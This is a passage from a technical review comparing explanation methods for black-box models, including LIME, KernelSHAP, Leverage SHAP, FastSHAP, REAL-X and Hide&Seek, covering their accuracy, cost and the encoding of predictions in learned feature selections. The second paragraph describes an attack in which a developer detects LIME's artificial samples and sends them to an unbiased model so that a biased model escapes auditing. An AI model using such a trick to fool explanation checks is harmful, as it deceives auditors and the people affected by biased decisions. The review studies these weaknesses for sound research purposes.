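None of these repairs tests whether a sample could occur in real data. For tabular data, LIME draws each feature independently, so some of the samples it gives the black box describe people who could not exist. The linear model is then fitted to the black box's outputs for these samples as well as the realistic ones.

A dishonest developer can exploit LIME's artificial samples to hide a model's bias. Stadler and colleagues describe an attack, published by Slack and colleagues in 2020, in which the developer adds a classifier that detects whether an input looks like real data. The system then uses a biased model for real applicants and an unbiased one for LIME's samples. LIME therefore explains the unbiased model, and the bias doesn't appear in any explanation. A larger sample wouldn't expose it, since the additional queries would also go to the unbiased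 model.

One remedy is to draw samples that respect the relationships between features. CALIME does this by inferring causal relationships from a reference dataset. In tests by Khadka and colleagues, it had a higher R² than LIME on all nine networks for the breast cancer, mushroom and forest-cover datasets, but no advantage on any of the nine for credit default, income and car evaluation. On one income model, its R² was 0.456, compared with 0.946 for LIME.

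These figures show that the choice of samples can greatly change the measured fit in either direction. They don't show which explanation is better for a real input, because CALIME and LIME were each scored on their own samples. CALIME also needs data that a user with only black-box access to the model may not have.

### Why KernelSHAP's regression is better conditioned

The Shapley kernel has no width for the user to choose, and the regression that defines Shapley values has no ridge penalty to shrink the scores.

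Musco and Witter showed that if two sets of scores both have the required total, and the squared differences between them sum to D², then the weighted sum of squared differences between their predictions over all masks is D²/d, where d is the number of features. It doesn't matter which features the differences fall on. On the toy review, moving 0.1 of credit from "not" to "great" changes the predictions by as much as moving 0.1 from "plot" to "great". The full regression is therefore perfectly conditioned, and no two words are harder to tell apart than any others.

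Much of this comes from symmetry, since KernelSHAP's kernel treats all features alike, and so does LIME's when every mask is present. KernelSHAP has an advantage over LIME because it fixes the sum of the attributions in advance and has no width setting that can shrink the sample weights to almost zero.

The result applies to the complete set of masks, but KernelSHAP uses a sample. Suppose it drew only two masks of the toy review, one keeping "plot" and the other keeping "great" and "not". Each mask keeps or drops "great" and "not" together, so the sample would again determine only the sum of their attributions. Each mask also keeps what the other drops. KernelSHAP's software draws such complementary pairs because they usually reduce the error, but one pair is not enough here.

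### How Leverage SHAP chooses its masks

Leverage SHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression and changes the odds of drawing each mask. In statistics, the leverage of a row measures how much the solution depends on that row in particular. Computing it normally requires the whole table, which has about 2ᵈ rows. Musco and Witter proved that the leverage of a mask S is simply

1 / C(d, |S|)

where C(d, |S|) is the number of masks that keep |S| features. All the masks of one size therefore have a combined leverage of 1, whatever the size. To sample by leverage, it is enough to pick a size at random and then a random mask of that size. The regression corrects for the new odds by adjusting the weights.

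With ten features, KernelSHAP draws 39% of its samples from masks that keep one or nine features and 7% from masks that keep five. For leverage sampling, the shares are 22% and 11%. This more even spread better matches the Shapley value, which also gives every subset size the same total weight.

For a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the number of queries that Leverage SHAP needs is of the order

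d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regression error of its scores is then at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible. If ε and δ are fixed, the number of queries grows in proportion to d log d, or n log n in the notation of Musco and Witter. For a 231-word review, d log d is about 1,260 with natural logarithms. But the bound leaves out a constant factor, so a user can't calculate from it how many queries to make. Higher confidence also requires more queries, since going from 90% to 99% makes the second term ten times larger.

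The regression error measures how well the scores reproduce the black box's outputs, whereas users usually care about errors in the scores themselves. For these, Musco and Witter derive

Σ(estimated score − true score)² ≤ εγ Σ(true score)²

The factor γ compares the part of the outputs that the Shapley values don't reproduce with the part they do. It is zero for a purely additive model and grows with the interactions. On four real datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40. For the toy review it is 1.29, because "great" and "not" interact strongly. With ε at 0.1, the squared errors could add up to 0.022, enough to give "great" a negative score when its true score is 0.1. The toy review needs only eight queries for an exact answer, but a long text with similar interactions would have the same problem.

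Without an impractical search, no method can guarantee in general that every score is correct to within, say, a factor of two. Musco and Witter describe a value function that is zero for every mask except possibly one. If that mask exists, the features it keeps have non-zero scores; otherwise, all scores are zero. With a black box, finding out may require trying every mask. Small scores are therefore the least trustworthy in any sampled explanation.

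The theorem also doesn't quite cover the released software. The proof assumes that the number of masks of each size varies at random, while the software fixes it in advance. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds but haven't proved it.

### How much accuracy Leverage SHAP gains

Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets, using tree-based models, for which another algorithm can compute exact Shapley values. In the settings where sampling was necessary, Leverage SHAP halved KernelSHAP's squared error on average, which reduces the typical error in a score by about 29%. The gains varied by dataset. On the California housing data, which has eight features, Leverage SHAP's squared error was as low as 5% of KernelSHAP's. On the four datasets with the most features, which are closer to the cases where sampling matters most, it was between 49% and 75%.

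An older improvement makes a bigger difference. These are the squared errors relative to the true scores on the Communities dataset, with ten queries per feature.

| Method | Mean relative squared error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP without pairs | 0.118 |
| KernelSHAP with complementary pairs | 0.026 |
| Optimised KernelSHAP | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.014 |

Drawing masks in complementary pairs removed more than three quarters of the error. Leverage sampling without pairs had an error of 0.067, higher than KernelSHAP with pairs. Anyone writing their own version of KernelSHAP should therefore add pairing first.

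Leverage SHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP also depends on accurate values of v. When Musco and Witter added noise to the black box's outputs, Leverage SHAP remained more accurate at low and moderate noise levels, but at the highest levels the two methods were close and KernelSHAP sometimes did better. Such noise arises whenever an explainer estimates v by averaging over a few random draws for the missing features. Beyond some point, using extra queries to make each value of v more precise helps more than using them to add masks.

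### Models that need no sampling

For some models, sampling error is avoidable altogether. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, consider models whose value function is a product, so that keeping feature j multiplies the output by a fixed factor uⱼ. Weighted sums of such products cover decision trees, some models of patient survival, and logistic regression when its output is expressed as odds. For a single product, the Shapley value of feature i is

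φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − t + t uⱼ) dt

In the integral, t is the probability of keeping each of the other features, and integrating over t replaces the sum over all subsets. With two features whose factors are 2 and 3, the output is 1 with neither feature and 6 with both. The first feature's score is the integral of 1 + 2t, which is 2. The second feature's score is twice the integral of 1 + t, which is 3. The scores add up to 5, as they should, because the output rises from 1 to 6.

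QuadraSHAP gives the exact answer by evaluating the integral at half as many points as there are features, rounded up. Fewer points can be enough if the user accepts a small error. On a survival model with 396,065 features, an explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor with the exact version and 0.36 seconds with a tolerance of one millionth. Leverage SHAP's d log d queries, where d is the number of features, would come to about 5 million for this model, even without the constant factor.

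The method needs the factors themselves, so it can't explain a black box that can only be queried. When it applies, it gives exact scores that researchers can use to measure the errors of sampling methods. But it doesn't solve the problem of unrealistic inputs, because v still depends on what the model returns when some features are replaced.

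## What each approach costs and what accuracy is lost to speed

Training one explainer for all inputs takes a lot of computation at the start but avoids new queries to the model for each input. This saves computation overall only if the user needs enough explanations, and the scores may be less accurate.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training an explainer takes T queries, that fitting a separate additive model takes c queries per input, and that the trained explainer takes c₀. The two approaches have used the same number of queries after

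N = T / (c − c₀)

explanations. For example, an explainer that trains on 10,000 loan applications, with 20 masks of each and 50 passes through the data, uses 10 million queries. If KernelSHAP needs 1,000 queries per application and the trained explainer needs almost none, training pays for itself after about 10,000 explanations. Against a method that needs only 50 queries per application, it would take about 200,000.

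*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) measured this break-even point for an explainer that applies FastSHAP's training to neural operators, which are networks that predict the behaviour of physical systems such as fluids and accept measurements on grids of any size. The explainer broke even after about 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the physical system and the method it replaced. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside industry need that many explanations before the model changes. A company that shows an explanation with every prediction may need that many, and may care more about the delay before each explanation than about the total number of queries.

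Query counts leave out the computation needed to train the explainer's own network. L2X needs the black box's output only once for each training input, so by this measure its training takes almost no work. Running times include that computation, but they depend on hardware, software and the number of inputs explained.

### What the running times include

In the IMDB experiment by Vo and colleagues, AIM took 11.19 minutes to train and L2X took 6.90, while LIME took 551.42 minutes to explain the reviews. LIME's time would double with twice as many reviews. LIME could have explained about 2% of its reviews in the time AIM took to train, so AIM saves time on all but a small batch.

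Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, timed several methods on one machine. Their own method, also called Hide&Seek, trains a selector and a predictor together, as L2X does, but blends each feature with a random replacement value instead of keeping or dropping it. The times below cover training on 10,000 rows of synthetic data and explaining 10,000 rows.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
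| SHAP, with an algorithm specific to decision trees | 2 seconds |
| L2X | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 76 seconds |
| LIME | 10 minutes 54 seconds |
| INVASE | 78 minutes 52 seconds |

INVASE was slower than LIME here, although it learns one explainer for all inputs. LIME took about 0.065 seconds per row, so INVASE would take less total time only when explaining more than about 72,000 rows. INVASE was slow partly because it made 10,000 passes through the training data, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek made 500. With 500 passes, INVASE would have taken about four minutes, but its trial-and-error training may need the extra passes to work well.

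L2X was fast but inaccurate with this much data. When the label depended on the product of two features, it found 30% of the relevant features, but it found all of them after training on a million rows. Getting enough data can therefore be harder than getting enough computing time, especially for a hospital or small lender with only a few thousand records.

The two-second result shows that speed alone doesn't justify a learned explainer when the model being explained is a set of decision trees that the user can inspect.

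### How learned Shapley values compare with KernelSHAP's

Jethani and colleagues measured how many queries per input other methods needed to match FastSHAP's accuracy, rather than giving FastSHAP and KernelSHAP equal numbers of queries. They used converged KernelSHAP scores as the correct answers. The ranges below cover datasets on news articles, census records and company bankruptcies.

| Method | Queries needed to match FastSHAP |
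|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with complementary pairs | 250 to 1,000 |
| Averaging over random feature orderings | 300 to 1,000 |
| The same, with paired orderings | 200 to 500 |

KernelSHAP is less accurate than FastSHAP below these numbers and more accurate above them. A user who needs a more accurate explanation for one person can run KernelSHAP with more masks, but running FastSHAP again returns the same scores. On a small table, the extra accuracy may also take little computation. The census data have 12 features, so 4,096 queries cover every subset and give the exact Shapley values.

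Computing true Shapley values was impractical for images, so Jethani and colleagues ranked the patches of each image by their scores and kept or removed growing shares of the top-ranked patches. They used a separate model, trained on masked images, to measure how often the original label stayed the same. The table gives the area under each resulting curve. KernelSHAP used the same surrogate as FastSHAP to handle missing patches.

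| Test | FastSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top patches kept (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, top patches removed (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette, top patches kept (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Imagenette, top patches removed (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Each method scored best on one kind of test on both datasets. Jethani and colleagues call FastSHAP the most versatile method because it did well on both kinds, but we can't tell from these results which method came closer to the Shapley values. They also ran KernelSHAP at its software's default settings, and its explanations were visibly noisy, so more masks might have improved them.

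The difference in speed was much clearer. FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds. KernelSHAP with a plain zero baseline, which needs no training, took 454 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 1,090 minutes on Imagenette. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 146 on Imagenette, so its total time, including training, was lower after about 1,530 CIFAR-10 images or 135 Imagenette images. These break-even points are far lower than OperatorSHAP's, partly because KernelSHAP took between 27 and 65 seconds per image and partly because FastSHAP's networks started from pretrained ones.

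A learned explainer has its largest advantage when there are many features and the number of KernelSHAP queries doesn't increase to match. Stiller and colleagues tested this on the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, where each grid point is a feature. The table shows the median correlation of each method's scores with reference scores, which took 300,000 queries each.

| Grid points | Queries by KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP's correlation | OperatorSHAP's correlation |
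|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 0.946 | 0.985 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.050 | 0.900 |

In the last row, KernelSHAP had only two masks per feature, too few for a reliable regression. OperatorSHAP, which had learned from many other inputs, still produced useful scores. But KernelSHAP did better on airflow around a cylinder, with 64 features and 1,024 queries, where its correlation was 0.991 and OperatorSHAP's was 0.946.

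### Learning Shapley values for text

Long texts also have many features, and each query may require running a large language model. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained explainers for two classifiers based on the language model BERT. One classifier judged whether Yelp reviews were positive. The other used the MNLI dataset and judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

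The reference scores average each word's effect over 25 random orderings of the words. Another BERT network was then trained to predict these scores from the text alone. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the words agreed with the reference ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.47 |
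| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.51 | 0.60 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.70 | 0.74 | 123.29 |
| Learned explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 | under 0.05 |

The learned explainer beat KernelSHAP with 200 masks on both datasets and lost to KernelSHAP with 8,000. It also beat KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks on Yelp, but that result is less certain because the reference scores came from the same procedure as the explainer's training scores, which may favour the explainer. When Yang and colleagues instead removed each method's top-ranked words and measured the drop in the classifier's accuracy, the learned explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 200 masks but worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000 or 8,000.

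Most of the computing time went into the reference scores, which took about 184 seconds per Yelp review on an A100 graphics processor. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 reviews were enough for good performance, and scoring that many would take about 255 hours. Excluding the time to train the network, the learned explainer saves time overall after about 27,500 reviews compared with KernelSHAP using 2,000 masks, or about 269,000 compared with KernelSHAP using 200.

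FastSHAP needs no reference scores, but Yang and colleagues had trouble training it on BERT. The language models filled so much of the processor's memory that the team could use only small batches of texts, with 32 masks per text. The resulting explainer scored 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI, below KernelSHAP with 200 masks.

A compromise is to combine the learned scores with a few random orderings of the text being explained. On Yelp, agreement with the reference was 0.52 for two orderings alone, 0.61 for the learned scores alone, and 0.64 for the combination. With five orderings, the combination reached 0.71, only slightly above the 0.69 from the orderings alone. The learned scores are therefore most useful when the user can run only a few queries, and the added queries can pick up rare words that the network handles badly.

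### Why noisy training scores can be enough

Yang and colleagues used 25 orderings for each review because they wanted reliable scores to learn from. In 2024, Covert and colleagues proposed training on noisy estimates instead, an approach they called stochastic amortization. It can work because errors in the training scores cancel out across many inputs if they average to zero.

Consider the review "great", "not", "plot" again. A single random ordering of the words gives "great" a score of either 0.4 or −0.2, with equal probability, and the average is its Shapley value of 0.1. Suppose a network sees many similar reviews, each with a score from one ordering. If it predicts g for "great", its average squared error is

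½(0.4 − g)² + ½(−0.2 − g)² = (g − 0.1)² + 0.09

The 0.09 is the variance of the noisy scores. It doesn't depend on g, so the best prediction is still 0.1. More generally, if a noisy score s has an average equal to the true score φ, then

E[(s − g)²] = (φ − g)² + Var(s)

Noise increases the training loss but doesn't change which prediction minimises it. With only a few examples, the network might still learn the wrong value. Averaging 100 noisy scores reduces the standard error from 0.3 to 0.03.

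Averaging doesn't remove bias. If every training score for "great" were 0.05 too high, the network would learn 0.15 instead of 0.10, however many reviews it saw. A network trained on LIME's scores would likewise learn the shrinkage that LIME's ridge penalty causes. Averaging also requires similar inputs, so random errors may not cancel for an applicant with unusual finances.

FastSHAP's training relies on the same principle, because each mask gives only a noisy estimate of how to change the network. Jethani and colleagues showed that averaging over more inputs per training step reduces this noise in proportion to the number of inputs.

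FastSHAP's poor results on text are more likely due to the small training batches and the large number of words than to the number of masks. Yang and colleagues reasoned that training with 32 masks per text amounts to approximating KernelSHAP with 32 masks, which is very unreliable. But FastSHAP applies what it learns from each text to the others, and Jethani and colleagues used only 32 to 64 masks per input in their successful experiments on tabular data. Longer training might have compensated for the small batches.

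### When there is little pattern to learn

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed GRAIL, which explains classifiers of time series, such as heartbeat recordings, by scoring named stretches of the signal. GRAIL removes a stretch by replacing it with a plausible alternative from a generative model. The full calculation, which they call exact, takes 2.7 to 12.5 seconds per signal. They also trained fast networks to replace this calculation, and use the name GRAIL-FAST for two different designs.

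The first design, a single-pass network trained with FastSHAP's objective, is about 700 to 3,200 times faster than the exact version. Menadjiev and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between the scores and the change in the classifier's output when GRAIL replaced each stretch of the input. On two synthetic datasets with weak signals, the network's correlations were −0.18 and 0.00, while the exact version's were 0.62 and 0.78 on the same examples. The network's training had removed stretches differently from the test, but retraining it with the test's method made almost no difference. Menadjiev and colleagues concluded that the classifier's response to a replaced stretch is close to noise on such data, so a single-pass network has little to learn from.

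The second design weakens that explanation. It learns directly from the exact version's scores and also receives a profile of how the classifier's output changes when parts of the signal are hidden. It is 290 to 710 times faster than the exact version.

| Dataset | Exact version | Second fast design |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Synthetic signals with added background variables | 0.92 | 0.69 |
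| Heartbeats, two older collections | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Heartbeats, LUDB collection | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The second design still lost the most on synthetic data, but it did far better than the first, so those data must contain a pattern that a network can learn. Its advantage may come partly from the sensitivity profile, which requires new queries to the classifier for every signal. Yang and colleagues' compromise also improved learned scores by adding a few queries about the input being explained. The LUDB test had only 20 heartbeats, and the gap there was not statistically significant.

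This design also saves time overall after relatively few explanations. Its network trained on the exact version's scores for 400 to 1,000 signals, so it makes up the time spent computing those scores after roughly that many explanations, plus some more to make up the training time.

### Unfamiliar inputs and updated models

FastSHAP's proof that a perfectly trained network returns exact Shapley values covers only inputs from its training distribution. The training objective does not limit the error on other inputs. KernelSHAP's regression is not restricted to that distribution, although the black box may produce odd outputs for an unusual input.

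Yang and colleagues trained an explainer on Yelp reviews and used it to explain the Yelp classifier's predictions on sentences from film reviews, a moderate change of subject. Its agreement with the reference scores was about 0.50, compared with 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 masks, and it was more than 90 times faster. Words such as "terrible" mean much the same in both kinds of review, so this is weak evidence of how the explainer would perform on legal documents or in another language. Yang and colleagues advise against using such explanations on a new domain without checking them.

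Checking a sample need not take much compute. Running KernelSHAP with 1,000 queries on one input in every hundred adds an average of ten queries per explanation. A random sample may miss rare kinds of input, so it makes sense to check the most unusual inputs first.

A learned explainer needs retraining whenever the black box is updated, as Menadjiev and colleagues note of their fast network, so it saves queries only if the updates are far enough apart. Suppose a bank explains 500 loan decisions a day, and training its explainer takes 10 million queries. KernelSHAP, at 1,000 queries per decision, would use that many in 20 days. The learned explainer therefore saves queries if the bank updates its credit model once a month, but not if it does so every week. Starting from the old explainer's weights might shorten the retraining.

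An outdated explainer can be hard to notice because its scores may still add up correctly. Suppose an update raises the model's output for the toy review from 0.2 to 0.5, while its output for the empty review stays at 0.5. The scores should now add up to 0, but the old network returns 0.1 for "great", −0.4 for "not" and 0 for "plot". If the user applies FastSHAP's correction with the new model's outputs, it adds 0.1 to each score, giving 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 0, but "plot" gets a score of 0.1 even if the new model ignores it as the old one did.

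## How a learned explainer can hide the prediction in its choice of features

Even an up-to-date explainer can mislead users if its selector and predictor were trained together, because the choice of features alone can reveal the prediction. Researchers call this failure "encoding."

Suppose every review in a collection contains the word "plot", and the selector may keep one word of each review. It could keep "plot" when the classifier rates the whole review negative, and some other word when the rating is positive. The predictor trains on these selections and learns that "plot" means "negative". It then predicts the ratings correctly, but the classifier ignores "plot", so a user who sees only that word can't tell why the classifier rated the review negative.

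This code lowers the training loss. Without a code, the best word to select from the toy review is "not", with a log loss of 0.59. If the other negative reviews also score 0.2, a predictor that has learned the code will output 0.2 whenever it receives "plot", and the loss for "plot" will fall from 0.69 to 0.50, equal to the loss from using the whole review.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes an even simpler code, in which the selector picks a full stop from each positive text and a comma from each negative one.

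### One feature can be enough

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues proved that training the selector and predictor jointly favours encoding the prediction in the choice of features. Their first lemma covers methods, such as INVASE, that penalize each additional selected feature. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector and predictor that reach the optimum of their objective keep at most one feature of any input.

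The proof relies on the number of masks that keep at most one feature. With d features, there are d masks that keep exactly one and one mask that keeps none. The selector can classify the input itself and give each class its own mask, so the predictor only has to look up which class the mask stands for. The prediction is then already perfect, and keeping a second feature would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so 785 masks are available to represent the ten classes.

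A mask can encode class probabilities as well as a single class. For example, 307,721 masks keep at most two of 784 pixels, and each could stand for a different set of probabilities. Jethani and colleagues used this idea to extend the result to inputs that don't fully determine the class.

L2X has no penalty, but the same problem arises if a user picks the smallest K that still gives accurate predictions. In both cases, it occurs only if the predictor can detect which features are missing. This is easy when every missing feature has the same stand-in value, such as zero.

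### Features that decide which others matter

A selector can also leave out an important feature while showing only relevant ones. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain, where troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may determine which scan is informative. If troponin is abnormal, the informative scan is an image of the heart, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray. They use the term "control-flow feature" for a feature that only determines which others matter.

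Puli and colleagues give a smaller example that works like three fair coins. The label copies coin A with 90% probability when coin C lands heads, and coin B with 90% probability when C lands tails. C is therefore the control-flow feature, and a complete explanation shows C and whichever of A and B is relevant.

A selector can leave out C by showing only A when C lands heads and only B when C lands tails. The predictor can infer how C landed from which coin it is shown, so it predicts as well as it would from all three. Leaving out C makes the explanation one feature shorter, so any penalty on the number of features makes this the better solution.

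The second lemma of Jethani and colleagues extends this to any decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. The proof compares a selector that keeps every relevant feature with one that keeps only the features at the end of the branch. Either selection is enough to model the label perfectly, because each set of features at the end of a branch identifies that branch. The shorter selection has the lower penalty, so the best solution omits the control-flow features, which determine the branch. A doctor reading such explanations would see a heart image for one patient and a chest X-ray for another, but would not learn that troponin determined which image was used.

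### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X guards against encoding by training the predictor separately. The predictor maximises

E[log q(y | m(x, r))]

where r is a random mask that keeps each feature with probability one half, whatever the input. The selector's objective is the same as in joint training, with a penalty for each feature kept. Since r has no connection with the class, the predictor can learn only what the kept values imply. If half the reviews in the collection are positive, its answer to "plot" alone is about 0.5. The loss goes back to 0.69, and the selector does better with "not".

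The three coins show how far this protection goes. The losses below come from the probabilities in the example and assume perfect training.

| Coins shown | Loss if the predictor trains with the selector | Loss if it trains on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| C and the relevant coin | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Only the relevant coin | 0.325 | 0.441 |
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Under joint training, including C doesn't lower the loss. Under REAL-X, leaving out C raises the loss by about 0.12, because a predictor given only coin A has no information about whether A is relevant. REAL-X therefore keeps C if the penalty per feature is below about 0.12. If the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.25, the best solution again leaves out C and shows only the relevant coin.

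### Evidence from digits and chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues used the same kind of training for EVAL-X, a separate network that scores explanations. EVAL-X learns from random masks and then predicts the label from the features an explainer selected. It can't have learned how the explainer encodes predictions in its choice of features, so a large drop in accuracy may mean that the explainer is doing this.

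*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) compares four methods on MNIST, all trained on the real labels, not a black box's outputs. For each method, it uses the setting that keeps the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a network that sees the whole image. One of the four, BASE-X, is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains its two networks jointly.

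| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X kept a single pixel of each image, and its predictor still identified the digit 96% of the time. One pixel's value can't provide that much information, so the choice of pixel must have encoded the digit. Given the same pixel, EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X also appeared to signal some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none. The 30-point gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is the best evidence that training the predictor separately from the explainer helps, because BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X.

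INVASE's result is harder to interpret. It selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation, and a selection that doesn't change can't encode the prediction. Part of its drop may come from EVAL-X. EVAL-X is trained on masks that keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, and almost never on sparse ones, so it has to extrapolate to the small selections that explainers produce. REAL-X may also benefit from being scored by a network trained in the same way as its own predictor.

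Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on synthetic data with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X's scores were slightly too low, but REAL-X ranked first by both measures. This is stronger evidence for using EVAL-X on small tables than on images, where nobody can train a model for every subset.

The experiments also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. Each method was at least 73% accurate with its own predictor. With EVAL-X instead, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

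Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. The methods appeared in random order, and ties were allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This comparison doesn't use EVAL-X, so REAL-X's lead can't come from having an evaluator that matches it. But the radiologists judged what a doctor would need to see, which may differ from what a network relies on.

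### What separate training costs

REAL-X's predictor has to handle every possible subset of features. There are about 10²³⁶ subsets of 784 pixels, and the selector will use only a few of them. A jointly trained predictor can specialize in the subsets it receives.

Several results suggest that this difference matters. On one synthetic dataset, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X's predictions got worse quickly as they raised the penalty, and suspect that its predictor had seen too few sparse masks. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues could not train REAL-X on hospital discharge summaries with any of the five penalty settings they tried.

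### Replacing removed features with random draws

Ellinson and colleagues designed Hide&Seek to keep joint training but remove the signal that makes it easy for the predictor to decode a prediction hidden in the choice of features. In one of their examples, a café sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If a missing temperature always appears as zero, the selector can keep the temperature on cool days and remove it on warm ones. The predictor then treats zero as "warm" and is always right.

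They call temperature a switch feature here because only the range it falls in matters. The term covers control-flow features and also features that affect the output directly, as temperature does in this example.

Their theorem applies the same trick to any switch feature. A selector that always keeps the switch can be changed to drop it whenever its value falls in one chosen range, with the predictor treating a missing switch as a value in that range. The predictions don't change, but the selector keeps fewer features, so the training objective improves.

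The frequency of the switch's most common range is a lower bound on how often the switch can be missing from explanations. Some solution beats the correct one on the training objective and misses the switch at least that often. If the switch has two equally likely ranges, it can be missing from half of the explanations. The bound doesn't predict how often a trained network will miss the switch, because training may not find this solution or may find a worse one.

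Hide&Seek's predictor receives a mixture for each feature j:

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

The selector sets mⱼ between 0 and 1, xⱼ is the feature's real value, and x̂ⱼ is a random draw from its values in the training data. When mⱼ is 0, the predictor sees a temperature from some other day, which looks as normal as the real one. The mixture changes smoothly with mⱼ, so ordinary gradients can train both networks. A penalty on the mⱼ keeps the selections short.

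Suppose warm and cool days are equally common, and the selector again keeps the temperature only on cool days. On warm days, the random replacement is equally likely to be warm or cool. A warm reading still means the day is warm, but a cool reading is correct only two times in three. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, so training favors a selector that keeps the temperature every day.

The code is now unreliable but still carries some information. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if masks are all-or-nothing and each replacement is drawn from the conditional distribution given the kept features. Their argument assumes that the set of kept features is fixed, but a selector chooses the set after reading the input. The café example has only one feature, so the random draw is already the conditional draw. Even so, three quarters of the readings are cool, compared with half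 of the days. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for "knockoffs", a more elaborate kind of replacement that they also tried.

### How often each method finds the switch

Three teams tested explainers on synthetic data in which the sign of an eleventh feature, the switch, decides which of two formulas generates the label. The teams are Jethani and colleagues, Ellinson and colleagues, and Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024, *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*). The table shows how often each method selected the switch, with a range where results varied between datasets.

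| Method | Jethani and colleagues | Oosterhuis and colleagues | Ellinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24% to 62% | 51% to 57% | about 58% |
| INVASE | 38% to 47% | 41% to 56% | about 51% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hide&Seek | not tested | not tested | 100% |

Ellinson and colleagues point out that INVASE's rate is close to the 50% in their bound. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the second lemma of Jethani and colleagues also applies to these data and implies that the best solution under joint training never selects the switch. Rates between 0% and 100% may therefore show only that training stopped short of that solution. L2X had to select five of the eleven features, and a random choice would include the switch 45% of the time, so its rate of 58% is only 13 points above chance.

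The switch feature accounted for almost all of the relevant features that INVASE missed. When Ellinson and colleagues added it to INVASE's selections by hand, the selections included more than 99% of the relevant features on all three datasets.

But a missing switch doesn't prove that a method encodes the prediction. In single runs on the same kind of data, LIME selected the switch 18% of the time, and SHAP's algorithm for decision trees selected it 81% of the time. LIME has no predictor that could learn a code. It probably missed the switch because a linear fit gives little weight to a feature that mainly changes how other features act.

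Hide&Seek draws each replacement independently, so its predictor might learn to recognise unlikely combinations when features are correlated. Ellinson and colleagues tested this by raising the correlation between every pair of features up to 0.9. Hide&Seek still found the switch at least 99% of the time.

### Formal definitions of leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues defined the problem without referring to any particular method. A selector has no label leakage if

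p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

for every selection it can make. Here S is the set of selected features and x_S their values. Once someone knows the values, learning that the selector chose them should reveal nothing more about the label. A selector has no feature leakage if its choice also reveals nothing about the values it left out.

In their example, two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

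| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | feature 1 is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | feature 2 is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | feature 2 is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Someone who knows this table can recover both features and the label from every selection, even though the selector shows only 0.75 features on average. Without leakage, they would need to see both features to be sure of the sum.

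Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of choosing a set depends only on the values in that set. They built a test with ten binary features and calculated the best accuracy any leak-free selector could reach for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, another network that selects features, all beat that limit, so all four leak.

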